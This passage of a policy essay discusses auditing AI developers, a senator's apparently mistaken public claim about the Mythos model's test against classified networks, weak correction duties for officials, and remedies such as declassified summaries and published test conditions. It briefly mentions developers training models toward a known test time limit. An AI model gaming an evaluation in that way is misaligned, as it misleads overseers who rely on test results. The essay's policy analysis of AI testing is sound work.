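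They also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that has inspected American accounting firms since the scandals of the early 2000s. These measures would make audits slower and more expensive. Because only a handful of firms are qualified, strict independence rules could at first leave some companies with no auditor to hire.

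### Officials who repeat a mistaken claim

Almost all of these duties fall on developers. If Anthropic had announced that Mythos broke into almost all of America's classified systems, investors could have sued over a false statement and regulators could have asked for the evidence. Senator Warner, who made the claim, faced neither risk. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from being sued for what they say in a hearing, so that they can criticise powerful people and companies without fear. That protection doesn't extend to press releases, but no law requires a senator to correct an honest mistake in either setting.

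Federal agencies have a weak duty to correct themselves. Under the Information Quality Act of 2000, people can ask an agency to correct information it has published. But the government's guidelines exempt press releases, and the law doesn't apply to Congress. The Act would not have helped anyone challenge Warner's statement or the anonymous briefings about DeepSeek's chips.

Officials are equally free to understate a danger. The White House statement of 3 December also repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters' report of the statement mentions no evidence for this. California's ban would not apply to the officials who made the assessment, but it might apply to the companies, which joined in repeating it, if the risk were large enough to count as catastrophic.

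### Remedies and their costs

Once an official has described a test in public, the agency could publish a short declassified summary of it. An invented example for the Mythos test might read: "Our testers used Mythos Preview on a sample of classified networks, starting from an employee's account. It found flaws in most of them within a day, and the testers exploited some. We have repaired those flaws." This summary names no system, and it gives most of the details missing from Warner's sentence.

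A foreign intelligence service could still learn from the summary that an ordinary account had been a useful starting point. Waiting for the repairs reduces that harm but lets a mistaken version circulate in the meantime. The agency could immediately publish a cryptographic hash of the full report, as Anthropic did for unrepaired flaws, so that people could later check that nobody had rewritten it. Officials would also choose what to include in the summary, and Powell's speech on Iraq showed how misleading a selection can be. The senior members of both parties on the intelligence committees could therefore read the full report and say whether the summary was fair.

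Publishing test conditions would be less risky, because it doesn't require describing any particular weakness. SB 53 already requires large developers to summarise their assessments and results. A legislature could also require them to report the model version, the test conditions and the number of attempts. Government testers could give the same details for classified benchmarks while keeping the tasks secret. Some conditions would help a competitor or an attacker, and developers could train models towards a known time limit, but Anthropic's account of the Firefox test included most of this information and no harm was reported.

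Congress could also make its own record easier to correct. With little effort, the Banking Committee could have published a transcript soon after the June hearing, so that readers could check Warner's words in context. The House and Senate could each adopt a rule asking members to add a note to the record when they learn that they have described an event inaccurately. Britain's code of conduct for ministers already requires them to correct inadvertent errors to Parliament at the earliest opportunity, though the prime minister decides what happens if they don't.

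A note in a hearing record would give reporters and later lawmakers a correction from the speaker to cite, though it won't reach many of the people who saw the viral posts. The main danger is that opponents would demand corrections to opinions and forecasts to harass a member, so the rule should cover only claims about specific past events.

Making Warner retract his statement on an anonymous official's word would also be a mistake, since his version may be closer to the truth. A fair note could say that he was describing an authorised test, that he heard about it from General Rudd, and that the NSA has not said publicly how many systems the testers entered.
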